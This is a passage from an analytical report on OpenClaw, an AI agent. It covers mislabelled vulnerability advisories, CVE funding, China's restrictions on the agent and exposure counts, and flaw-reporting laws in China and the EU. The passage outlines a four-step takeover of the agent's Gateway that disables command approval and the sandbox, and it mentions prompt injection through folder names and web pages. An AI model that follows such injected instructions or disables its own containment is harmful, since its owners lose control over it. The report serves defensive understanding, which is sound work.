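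The error arose when the Dutch software took CERT-Bund's version range for the whole program and attached it to a single flaw in the plugin. CERT-Bund itself had probably not made a mistake. Its bulletin covered dozens of OpenClaw flaws, and one range for the whole program makes sense in such a bulletin because most users will fix everything with one update. heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved*, which appears to describe the same bulletin, puts the number of flaws at 67.

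Spain's national cybersecurity institute made the product error in a different form. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28474* (2026), last changed on 6 May, describes the plugin correctly but lists OpenClaw before version 2026.2.6 as the vulnerable product. This can cause a false alarm for people who never installed the plugin. It can also lead to a missed flaw, because the plugin has its own version number. A user could update OpenClaw, keep an old copy of the plugin and get a clean report from a scanner that checks only the main program.

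Even the official CVE record has the wrong package address for the plugin. It lists "openclaw-nextcloud-talk" instead of "@openclaw/nextcloud-talk", so a scanner that needs an exact match would find nothing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28474* (2026), an entry in a database for scanners, has the correct name. Many CVE records have no machine-readable name. In Starks (2026), *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, calls this the CVE programme's most important problem.

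People introduced errors too. On 6 March, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) attributed seven flaws to the Nextcloud plugin, but only CVE-2026-28474 was in the plugin. Several of the others were in OpenClaw's main program, and one needed version 2026.2.14. An OpenClaw user without the plugin would have concluded that the warning did not apply to them.

### The wrong version number in Western Australia

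In its notice of 9 March, Western Australia's WASOC treated OpenClaw 2026.1.29 as safe, although that version still had all six of the listed flaws.

| Identifier | Where the flaw was | First version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28446 | Voice-call extension | 2026.2.1 |
| CVE-2026-28470 | Rules for approving commands | 2026.2.2 |
| CVE-2026-28472 | The Gateway's check on new devices | 2026.2.2 |
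| CVE-2026-28474 | Nextcloud Talk plugin | 2026.2.6 of the plugin |
| CVE-2026-28466 | Approval of commands on connected devices | 2026.2.14 |
| CVE-2026-28484 | A script for people who contribute code | 2026.2.15 |

The developers released version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, five days before they corrected the plugin's code. A user who installed exactly that version would have had every flaw in the main program, plus those in any of the listed add-ons they used. Someone already running 2026.2.1 might have read the notice and done nothing. WASOC did tell administrators to follow the vendor's instructions, and anyone who installed the newest release that day was safe from all six flaws. But it linked to openclaw-ai.net for those instructions instead of the project's GitHub page, which was a poor choice when fake copies of OpenClaw were circulating.

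One of the six, CVE-2026-28484, was no longer a valid entry when WASOC listed it. VulnCheck had withdrawn it three days earlier, on 6 March, according to the change log in *CVE-2026-28484* (2026) on the tracking site cvefeed. Belgium had listed it on the day of the withdrawal.

The version number in WASOC's notice belongs to a different flaw, CVE-2026-25253, the best known of OpenClaw's early ones. OpenClaw's control page, which runs in the user's browser, accepted the address of a Gateway from a link and automatically sent its access token there. The Hacker News describes how an attacker could take over a machine with one malicious web page:

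1. The victim opens the page, which causes the control page to send its token to the attacker.
2. The attacker's code, running in the victim's browser, uses the token to connect to the Gateway on the victim's machine.
3. It turns off the requirement that the user approve commands and moves the agent's tools out of their container.
4. It tells the Gateway to run any command the attacker likes.

CNCERT's first recommendation, keeping the Gateway off the internet, would not have prevented this attack, because the victim's own browser makes the connection. The container would not have prevented it either. Mav Levin, who discovered the flaw, explained that the developers had designed such defences to contain a misbehaving model, but this attacker could switch them off.

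CVE-2026-25253 scores 8.8 in version 3.1 of CVSS, one point below the plugin flaw, only because the victim has to open a page. Yet it threatened anyone who had logged in to the control page, while the plugin flaw threatened only the few people who used OpenClaw with Nextcloud Talk. An agency that ranked the two by score would have wrongly warned about the plugin flaw first.

WASOC's description of malicious websites that could hijack an agent "without any user interaction" resembles an attack through yet another flaw, reported in Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026). A website could try hundreds of Gateway passwords per second, because OpenClaw did not limit guesses from the user's own machine. The Gateway then approved the attacker as a new device without the user's confirmation. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report.

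Oasis Security published its findings on 26 February without a CVE identifier. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Could Let Websites Hijack AI Agents* then labelled the new attack CVE-2026-25253, the old flaw's identifier. If WASOC relied on that article or a similar one, it would have looked up the fix for the old flaw and found version 2026.1.29. This is a guess, but it would explain why one short notice combined the description of one flaw, the version that fixed another and the identifiers of six more.

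### The list of flaws under attack

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list contains only flaws that attackers have already used. CISA set it up under an earlier directive, BOD 22-01, which required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline.

In 2026, attackers repeatedly targeted LiteLLM, an open-source program that companies use to send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. A LiteLLM server stores a company's keys for all these providers, so an attacker who breaks into it can steal them all. In late April, attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how LiteLLM checks keys, within days of its publication. CISA had listed the flaw by 11 May, when *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported the listing.

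Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, allowed any logged-in user to run commands on the server. CISA listed it on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to address it, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*. The Hacker News gave the vulnerable versions as 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7. ThaiCERT, Thailand's response team, relayed the entry in *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*. It kept the identifier and score, which its March notice about OpenClaw had lacked.

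On 2 September CISA added seven more flaws, including a third one in LiteLLM. *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure* (Callahan, 2026) counts three of the seven as flaws in AI infrastructure. This count is generous because it includes Starlette, a general-purpose toolkit for web services, and Artifactory, a store for software packages. But many AI services depend on such components, and their users may not know it.

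CVSS scores alone would not have predicted the known attacks. The LiteLLM flaw from June scored 8.7 and came under attack. The OpenClaw plugin flaw scored 9.3, but CISA knew of no attacks on it at the time of its March assessment.

### A surge in flaws, and who pays for the numbers

The CVE programme had published over 67,000 new records in 2026 by mid-September, Starks reported, and one forecast put the year's total at 96,000. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate had roughly doubled within the year. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which finds flaws much faster than people do. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so response teams now have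 to identify those flaws among many more records.

Countries worldwide depend on the US government to pay for this numbering. In April 2025, when its contract was about to expire, MITRE warned that a lapse would degrade national vulnerability databases and advisories (Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*). CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute (Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*). If the contract had lapsed, existing records would have remained, but databases abroad would have lost their common source of new ones.

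When the extension ran out in March 2026, CISA said it would keep funding the programme. Even the programme's board had not seen the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. In June, a planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would have written CISA's role into law, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*. Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records, but the plan set no deadlines.

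The programme thus looks safer than it did in April 2025, but it still depends on one government's budget. CISA has had budget cuts, and some experts want another organisation to take over the programme. In October the agency announced that its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

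### European alternatives

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It was assigning its own numbers in 2026, but a record with a European number can still copy the American one. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-28484* shows the European number EUVD-2026-9929 for the flaw whose record VulnCheck withdrew, with VulnCheck's score and a description identical to the American record's. If the CVE programme stopped, ENISA could publish new records in its database but would need many more people to write them.

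The Global CVE scheme (GCVE), which the Luxembourg response team CIRCL started in 2025, goes further by giving each participating organisation its own prefix, so it can assign numbers without asking anyone. Existing CVE identifiers use the prefix 0. The scheme's database already includes GitHub advisories under their own numbers and German advisories such as BSI's *WID-SEC-W-2026-0542* (2026). Under these rules, MITRE could not have blocked VulnCheck's request for identifiers for 170 OpenClaw flaws.

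In Gooding's article, Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads CIRCL's security research, questioned whether a flaw with a GitHub number needs a CVE identifier at all. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore agreed that several kinds of identifier may be the future, but pointed out that many organisations ignore anything without a CVE. A flaw can also end up with duplicate numbers. VulDB's *OpenClaw up to 2026.2.14 /git-hooks/pre-commit command injection* (2026) marks the withdrawn flaw as a false positive but gives it two GCVE numbers, one based on its CVE identifier and one of VulDB's own. With dozens of issuers, someone has to work out which numbers refer to the same flaw and make sure a withdrawal reaches all of them.

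Neither European scheme can yet replace the CVE programme. GCVE would probably be less disrupted if American funding suddenly ended, because its members already issue numbers themselves. However, few scanners will benefit until their makers support those numbers.

### Risks that get no number

All these databases work best for mistakes in particular versions of a product that the developers can correct in the next version. Many of OpenClaw's risks are not of this kind. For example, the loose default settings for its tools are a design choice, so there is no corrected version for a scanner to compare with the installed one.

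The developers' assumptions also affect what counts as a flaw. One OpenClaw advisory in GitLab's database describes the program as an assistant under its user's control, and its scope is limited to that "trust model", which does not include protecting people who share an installation from one another. A company that sets up one agent for a whole department may consider the lack of protection a serious vulnerability, but by the project's standard the program is working as intended.

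Vulnerability databases cover only some prompt injection risks. CVE-2026-27001 records that OpenClaw copied the name of its working folder into the prompt without cleaning it, so an attacker could hide instructions in a folder name. The developers fixed this by removing the special characters that made it possible. Hidden instructions in ordinary web pages are a much more common danger, but the agent has to read those pages to do its job, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. A scanner may therefore find no known flaws in an up-to-date copy of OpenClaw, even if that copy reads strangers' web pages and has full access to its owner's email.

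## China's limits on OpenClaw in state bodies

In March 2026, Chinese state banks and government agencies reportedly received notices restricting the AI agent OpenClaw on their employees' devices. In the same weeks, several central authorities published advice on using it safely, and cities offered money to companies that built products on it.

| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
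| 5 February | Industry ministry | Warning about badly configured installations | Published advice |
| 10 March | CNCERT | Risk alert | Published advice |
| 11 March | NVDB, the industry ministry's vulnerability database | "Six dos and six don'ts" | Published advice |
| Reported 11 March | Unnamed authorities | Notices to state banks, other state companies and agencies | Unpublished orders, known from unnamed sources |
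| 12 March | National research centre for industrial information security | Warning to manufacturers | Published advice, partly worded as prohibitions |
| 13 March | Information security centre under the police ministry | Warning about exposed installations | Published advice |
| 17 March | State security ministry | Safety manual | Published advice |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers | Published advice |

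### The published advice

The industry ministry issued a warning in February after finding people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*, drawing on Reuters, pointed out that the warning was not a ban. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers for the agent when the ministry issued it.

The "six dos and six don'ts" were much more detailed. NVDB wrote them with companies that make agents and security products, and the full text is in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). NVDB gave separate advice for four uses:

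- In offices, keep OpenClaw on its own network segment, allow no unapproved copies on the internal network, and save complete logs.
- For writing code and maintaining systems, run it in a virtual machine or sandbox without administrator rights, and have a person approve important operations.
- As a personal assistant, let it open only the folders it needs, and encrypt the stored keys.
- For financial trading, have a person check key operations, and set up an emergency stop in case the agent starts placing orders uncontrollably.

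NVDB also advised all users to install the latest official version and turn on update reminders. This was clearer than the update advice in CNCERT's alert the day before, which confused some foreign readers. NVDB also advised users to avoid any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. It called all of this advice suggestions and attached no penalties, though some of the wording is strict.

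The industrial security centre warned manufacturers that an agent with too much control could stop a production line or damage machines. Its notice, also on Huanqiu, prohibited "in principle" giving OpenClaw system-level permissions and banned connecting it directly to an industrial control network. These prohibitions, too, are listed as recommendations.

Zhao (2026) reported in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* that the police ministry's centre mostly repeated CNCERT's advice but added that agents should run only commands on an approved list. The state security ministry, which runs civilian intelligence, gave similar warnings in its manual, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).

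In their 22 March guidelines, CNCERT and the association advised ordinary users to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers, Cui reported. The guidelines also covered cloud companies, which the earlier advice had mostly left out. According to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, these companies should assess and harden the servers they rent out, build in protective tools, and check the software they supply.

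### The unpublished notices

The public knows about the notices mainly from Bloomberg's 11 March 2026 report, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, had received the notices in the preceding days. The Straits Times published a fuller version of the report as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.

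The terms of the notices varied. Several recipients who had already installed OpenClaw had to tell their superiors, so that someone could check the device and perhaps remove the program. Certain employees could not install it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices required only prior approval. Only one person said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel, so that claim needs more caution than the rest. The industry ministry and the commission that oversees state companies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions.

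Some employees may use OpenClaw after getting approval, while others may not use it at all. Tom's Hardware reported these restrictions as a general ban in its headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

Other reporting makes it likely that some restrictions existed. People in banking told Liao and Chen that banks strictly limited OpenClaw on their internal networks, although some brokerages were trying it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* later listed bans at state companies and in several schools, though it may have relied partly on Bloomberg.

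The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS), a state university, took a milder approach. Its checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, told OpenClaw users to check whether the management port was open to the campus network, protect the Gateway with a token of at least 32 random characters, and keep secret research data out of the agent. These instructions would make little sense under a total ban. For technical details, the university linked to OpenClaw's own documentation and the American vulnerability database, so even a Chinese public body depended on foreign sources for its checks.

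### What China can and cannot control

Chinese state employers, like the South Korean companies that banned OpenClaw, can enforce their rules on office devices and networks but can do little to enforce them on laptops at home.

The state also has legal power over the companies that made OpenClaw easy to install. Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com, ByteDance and Baidu all offered one-click installation on their clouds within weeks, according to China Innovation Watch. Each could close the management port on every new server by changing one installation template. Getting a few companies to do this would probably protect more people than another warning to users. In the published guidelines, however, the authorities only advised the companies to improve their security.

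Domestic products built on OpenClaw or modelled on it are easier still to control because, as with a hosted model, the company can change them for everyone or close them. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, names Tencent's WorkBuddy, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Moonshot's Kimi Claw, among others. Tencent announced on 24 September that it would shut down another such product, QClaw, on 24 December, and stopped accepting new users immediately, according to HK01's *騰訊「龍蝦」宣佈將於12月24日停運 業務全面整合轉移WorkBuddy*. Tencent gave business reasons for the shutdown, but a regulator could have ordered it.

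Nobody could do this to OpenClaw itself because, as Claw Times noted, it has no central off switch. The code is on GitHub, which belongs to the American company Microsoft, and Steinberger, an Austrian, now works for OpenAI. By late January users had forked the code more than 11,500 times, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). GitHub counts every copy in another user's account as a fork, so most of these probably never became separate versions, but any of them could replace the original if it disappeared.

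China could use its internet filters to block GitHub, but this would cut Chinese developers off from much of the world's open-source code, and OpenClaw users from the fixes that Chinese agencies were urging them to install. Many users would turn to mirrors, which NVDB had told them to avoid. *MIIT NVDB Warns Against Fake OpenClaw Download Sites and Malware-Infected Installers* reports that attackers have also set up fake OpenClaw download sites with malware in the installers. Blocking GitHub would probably send more people to these sites.

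Private installations are the hardest to find because a copy on a home computer may not appear in any company's records. Gordon reported that in March, engineers were charging 500 yuan (about $72) to visit a customer and install OpenClaw, and that they also charged to remove it.

### How many installations were exposed

The published figures cover only copies of OpenClaw that anyone on the internet can reach. Researchers find these copies by scanning for the agent's page title, its lobster icon or other traces. The scans miss laptops behind home routers and, as Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* pointed out, many servers whose owners connect through a protected tunnel.

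The number of OpenClaw copies found can depend heavily on the search method. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* first reported 24,034 copies, found by searching for the page title, and within a day reported 40,214, found by searching for the icon. It presented the difference as growth, but some of it probably came from the change of method.

Two counts from late March differed even more. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live search on Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found almost 500,000 copies. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, used the same search engine on 31 March and found 63,070, about an eighth as many. That search covered four ports and counted only software that Censys had identified as OpenClaw in the past day or so. The lower figure seems more reliable because anyone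 can repeat the published query. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites the higher figure, but its source is probably Maor's search.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Worldwide | China | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Second to the US | Page titles |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | 37%, or about 15,000 | Icon |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard, cited by CyberDesserts | 135,000 | Not given | Several technical traces |
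| 13 March | Police ministry's centre, cited by Zhao | Over 200,000 | About 23,000 | Not given |
| March | Shanghai Jian Qiao University | Over 340,000 | Not given | "Public monitoring data" |
| Late March | Maor, cited by Claw Times | Almost 500,000 | Not given | Live Censys search |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | About 31,400 on three Chinese clouds | Censys search by port and product |

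*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, by the security company Hunt.io, gives a lower figure of just over 17,500 copies in 52 countries because it includes only those with the flaw CVE-2026-25253. Of these, 98.6% were on cloud or hosting companies' machines, so the scans mostly found rented servers rather than people's own computers.

The estimates for China differ much less than the worldwide totals. They range from about 15,000 in February to 40,886 on GeoDataViewer's undated *OpenClaw Exposure Map*. The map also shows 16,860 for the United States, 6,483 for Singapore, 3,628 for Germany and 2,454 for Japan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* also ranked China first, the United States second and Singapore third in February, but Censys ranked the United States ahead of China at the end of January.

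A server's location is weak evidence of where its user lives. SecurityScorecard found 45% of exposed copies on Alibaba's cloud but only 37% in China, so many of the Alibaba servers must have been in other countries. This means that some of the 31,400 copies on Chinese clouds were outside China, and that a change to Alibaba's template could protect users abroad. Singapore probably ranks high more because of its data centres than because its residents use OpenClaw unusually often.

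### Subsidies in the same weeks

Hefei's vouchers were one of several local offers. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to companies with a single shareholder, according to Gordon, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses of OpenClaw in robotics and industry. Tom's Hardware puts the Longgang maximum for app development at 2 million yuan and describes the policy as a draft open for public comment. The two Longgang figures are maximums rather than amounts paid, and they may refer to different parts of the same policy.

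Encouragement also came at the national level. On 11 March, the day NVDB published its advice, the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, offered each user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Providers usually charge for tokens, which are the pieces of text that a language model processes.

China had an economic reason to keep people using OpenClaw. The agent uses many tokens, so each new user is a potential customer for Chinese model companies. One of them, MiniMax, was worth about $49 billion by 11 March, more than Baidu, after its shares rose nearly 640% in two months. A city's subsidies for OpenClaw startups could therefore be compatible with a ministry's decision to keep the agent off bank computers. The two policies were harder to reconcile for a small company that took a grant in Wuxi and then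 had to work out which of half a dozen official warnings applied to it.

### Did the restrictions fail?

Use of OpenClaw in China continued after the notices. HK01 reported that Tencent opened QClaw to the public on 20 March and that it had several million users within a week. At the end of March, CyberDesserts found that about half of the exposed copies were on Chinese clouds and concluded that commercial use had not slowed.

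This is weak evidence that the notices failed. CyberDesserts also pointed out that the machines on those clouds mostly belonged to developers and startups, whereas the notices covered state employees. Office computers are usually behind a firewall, where an internet scan cannot detect them. A proper test would compare how many devices in state offices had OpenClaw before and after the notices, but no such figures are public.

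The Chinese authorities probably wanted to keep OpenClaw out of sensitive offices while everyone else used it with better settings. The notices would also fit a narrower aim of protecting only state systems, but much of the published advice was for companies and private users. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) described the warnings as an attempt to cool the craze, and Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) took a similar view. CyberDesserts reported that exposure worldwide fell by 53% between February and the end of March, which would suggest that settings were improving. But the comparison uses scans from two different companies, so the real fall could be much smaller or larger.

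Later policy also combined promotion and control. On 8 May, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines to promote the "standardized application and innovative development" of AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) called them high-level opinions that lay the groundwork for a policy framework. It is unclear whether the March notices are still in force, because the authorities never published them.

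Interest in OpenClaw fell sharply worldwide, so Chinese restrictions can explain at most part of the decline. Visits to its GitHub page fell from about 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April and were below 10 million by the end of August, according to Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026). Weekly downloads from npm, a site for software packages, peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March, then returned to their level before the craze. Huxiu attributes the decline to competing agents and Anthropic's decision to stop people from using Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, which doubled some users' costs. In China, many people had already given up by early April because setting up an agent took too much time, skill and money, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

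Capelouto's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reports that by 1 September the United States had more copies of OpenClaw than China. The restrictions may have contributed, but convenience is a likelier cause. ifeng's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026) attributes the decline in China partly to domestic agents that come with their own models and need little setup. Without any ban on private use, people who switched to these agents moved from OpenClaw, which the Chinese state could not control, to products that it could.

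## Laws that require software flaws to be reported to the state

Since September 2021, China has required software makers, including companies that sell their own agents there, to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. Since September 2026, the European Union has also required manufacturers to report flaws, but only once attackers are using them. The difference affects which governments learn of a flaw while users are still unprotected.

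### China's 2021 rules

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued the rules jointly. The rules came out on 12 July 2021 and took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). They apply to hardware and software suppliers, network operators, and the platforms and "white hat" researchers who look for flaws, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*.

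Suppliers have the strictest duty. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, they must pass every report of a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They must also give outsiders a way to report flaws and keep the logs for at least six months. The rules encourage them to pay rewards to people who find flaws.

A company's duty is less clear when the flaw is in somebody else's software. The rules only "encourage" companies to report such flaws, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw*. But Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, applies the two-day limit to network operators who discover a flaw. On that reading, a cloud company might have to report a flaw it finds in any program on its servers.

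Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, according to B2B Cyber Security's *China Unternehmen müssen Schwachstellen melden*. The security company Binary Defense lists two further bans, one on distributing tools that exploit flaws and one on sharing information about flaws with foreign entities other than the affected product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in OpenClaw can therefore tell OpenClaw's developers, but not CISA or Germany's response team. Those agencies have to wait until the developers tell them or the flaw becomes public.

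Researchers in many countries keep a flaw secret until the developers have fixed it, because the details help attackers. The Chinese rules differ in that the government also learns of the flaw before it is fixed, and researchers may not tell other governments.

### Log4Shell

Less than three months after the rules took effect, an engineer in China found Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws in history. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintain it. Log4j treated certain text as an instruction to fetch code from another server and run it, so an attacker only had to get a program to log such text, for example by typing it into a chat window or a login form.

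Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the Log4j flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. China's industry ministry learned of it from someone else on 9 December, 15 days later, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba Cloud Suspended In China Due To Failure In Reporting Log4j Flaw* (2021). Details of the attack were already spreading publicly by then, so the ministry had almost no advance notice.

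On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner for sharing information on cyber threats. The ministry imposed the six-month suspension because the company had not reported the flaw promptly, according to South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. Alibaba Cloud replied the next day that its engineer had followed "industry practice" by telling Apache and that it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was, as quoted in Caixin Global's *Alibaba concedes it was slow to report software bug* (2021).

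It is debatable whether Alibaba Cloud broke the rules. Log4j was Apache's product, so on the narrower reading the rules only encouraged the company to report the flaw to the ministry. The ministry's penalty fits that reading, since it suspended a partnership and, as far as the reports show, did not impose a fine. The penalty may still have led other Chinese companies to report flaws to the ministry early, even when the rules don't require it.

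Also on 22 December, CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint advisory on how to find and fix vulnerable copies of Log4j. This was four weeks after Chen's report and about twelve days after the flaw became public. The agencies could have done little before then, because no law required Apache to tell any of them about the flaw.

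The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents, and the board's first case was Log4Shell. In its July 2022 report, the board found no evidence that China knew of the flaw before its disclosure, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*. But the board's *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* raised "significant concerns" about the Chinese rules.

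The finding fits the dates, but it is little evidence of how the rules normally work. The ministry did not learn of Log4Shell early because Alibaba Cloud did not report it. If the company had met a two-day limit, the ministry would have known by 26 November, about two weeks before the public did.

The board also found that many companies could not quickly work out where they had the vulnerable code. A warning on 26 November would have been of limited use to them without a list of their software's components. The board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

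### What manufacturers must report in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market.

Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. The first is an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as a break-in that lets an attacker insert malicious code into its updates. A manufacturer does not have to report a flaw it finds in its own tests unless someone is exploiting it.

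ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting an exploited flaw, and an August edition lists what each report must contain.

| Report | Deadline | Required information about an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Manufacturer, product, a title, and the EU countries where the product is available, if known |
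| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | General nature of the flaw and the attack, what the manufacturer has done, what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Full description, severity, impact, details of the fix, and the attacker, if known |

After a severe incident, the manufacturer must file its final report within a month of its second. For a flaw, the final deadline depends on when a remedy is available. If a manufacturer takes three months to write a patch and has no other remedy to offer, it can file its final report more than three months after the attack. Under the reporting duty, the authorities learn quickly that a problem exists, but the duty does not itself set a deadline for fixing it.

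The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes "aware", which can be hard to determine. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* describes a customer who reports at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon that unknown processes are running on several devices and that data is leaving them. The manufacturer must assess the report immediately, and if it waits until Monday, its warning may be late. It is "aware" once it is sufficiently certain that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, even if it does not know the cause or the attacker.

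The European Commission does not require companies to have weekend staff, and a message that arrives outside business hours and goes unnoticed does not start the reporting clock. A company that reads its messages on Sundays can therefore face an earlier deadline than one that doesn't. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the compliance company Copla, recommends naming one person who can start the clock at any hour, and a backup. This goes beyond the law and suits his business, but users are better off if someone checks for messages outside business hours.

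Bakas also worries about old products. He suggests that a company pick a product it stopped selling in 2020 and ask whether it or its customer would hear first if someone exploited that product tomorrow. A company can't warn customers if it doesn't know they still run an old version. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How a report reaches other countries

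Manufacturers file through the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA built and runs. A report then travels as follows:

1. The manufacturer selects the national response team of the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' security.
2. The platform makes the report available to that team and to ENISA at the same time.
3. The team forwards it without delay to the teams of the other EU countries where the product is available.
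4. The teams share some of the information with their market surveillance authorities, which check products and can enforce the law.
5. Once the flaw is public, ENISA adds it to the European Vulnerability Database, with the manufacturer's agreement.

A French maker of baby monitors that also sells in Italy and Poland would file once, in France, and the French team would alert the Italian and Polish ones. A manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU files in the country of its authorised representative. If it has none, it uses the country of its importer, then of its distributor, and finally the country with the most users. If it files with the wrong team, that team may invalidate the report, in which case the manufacturer has to file again.

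Teams outside the EU get nothing through the platform. If the baby monitors are also sold in Thailand, ThaiCERT has to learn of the flaw from the manufacturer, a European colleague or the news. Users there probably benefit mainly from fixes made for European customers, which usually reach everyone.

### The first three months

The platform opened on 11 September, as scheduled. ENISA had published the platform's address and user manual only the day before, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The late notice may have done little harm, because ENISA advises manufacturers not to register until they have something to report, and an unverified representative can file up to 20 reports.

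Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the platform's first version is in English only and that companies have to type each report into a web form because their own systems cannot connect to it. The platform also miscalculated the deadline for the second report. It counted 48 hours from the early warning, so a manufacturer that filed its warning after two hours saw a deadline 22 hours too early. ENISA acknowledged the error in October and promised to correct it. An upgrade on 20 October changed how a manufacturer invites backup staff, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

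ENISA also postponed voluntary reports, which it had planned to accept after 11 September, and has not set a new date. A university researcher who sees attackers exploiting an agent cannot yet use the platform to tell all the affected countries, and has to contact a national team instead.

There is no public count of the reports so far, and ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028, so it is impossible to tell whether manufacturers are complying or whether any team has stopped an attack because of a report from abroad. Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, writes in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the September deadline "passed quietly". Jones also points out that at many suppliers the people who write the report are the ones who should be fixing the flaw. The required early warning is short and should take them little time. The 72-hour notification requires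 more information, and they may still be working on the fix when it is due.

### Free software under the Act

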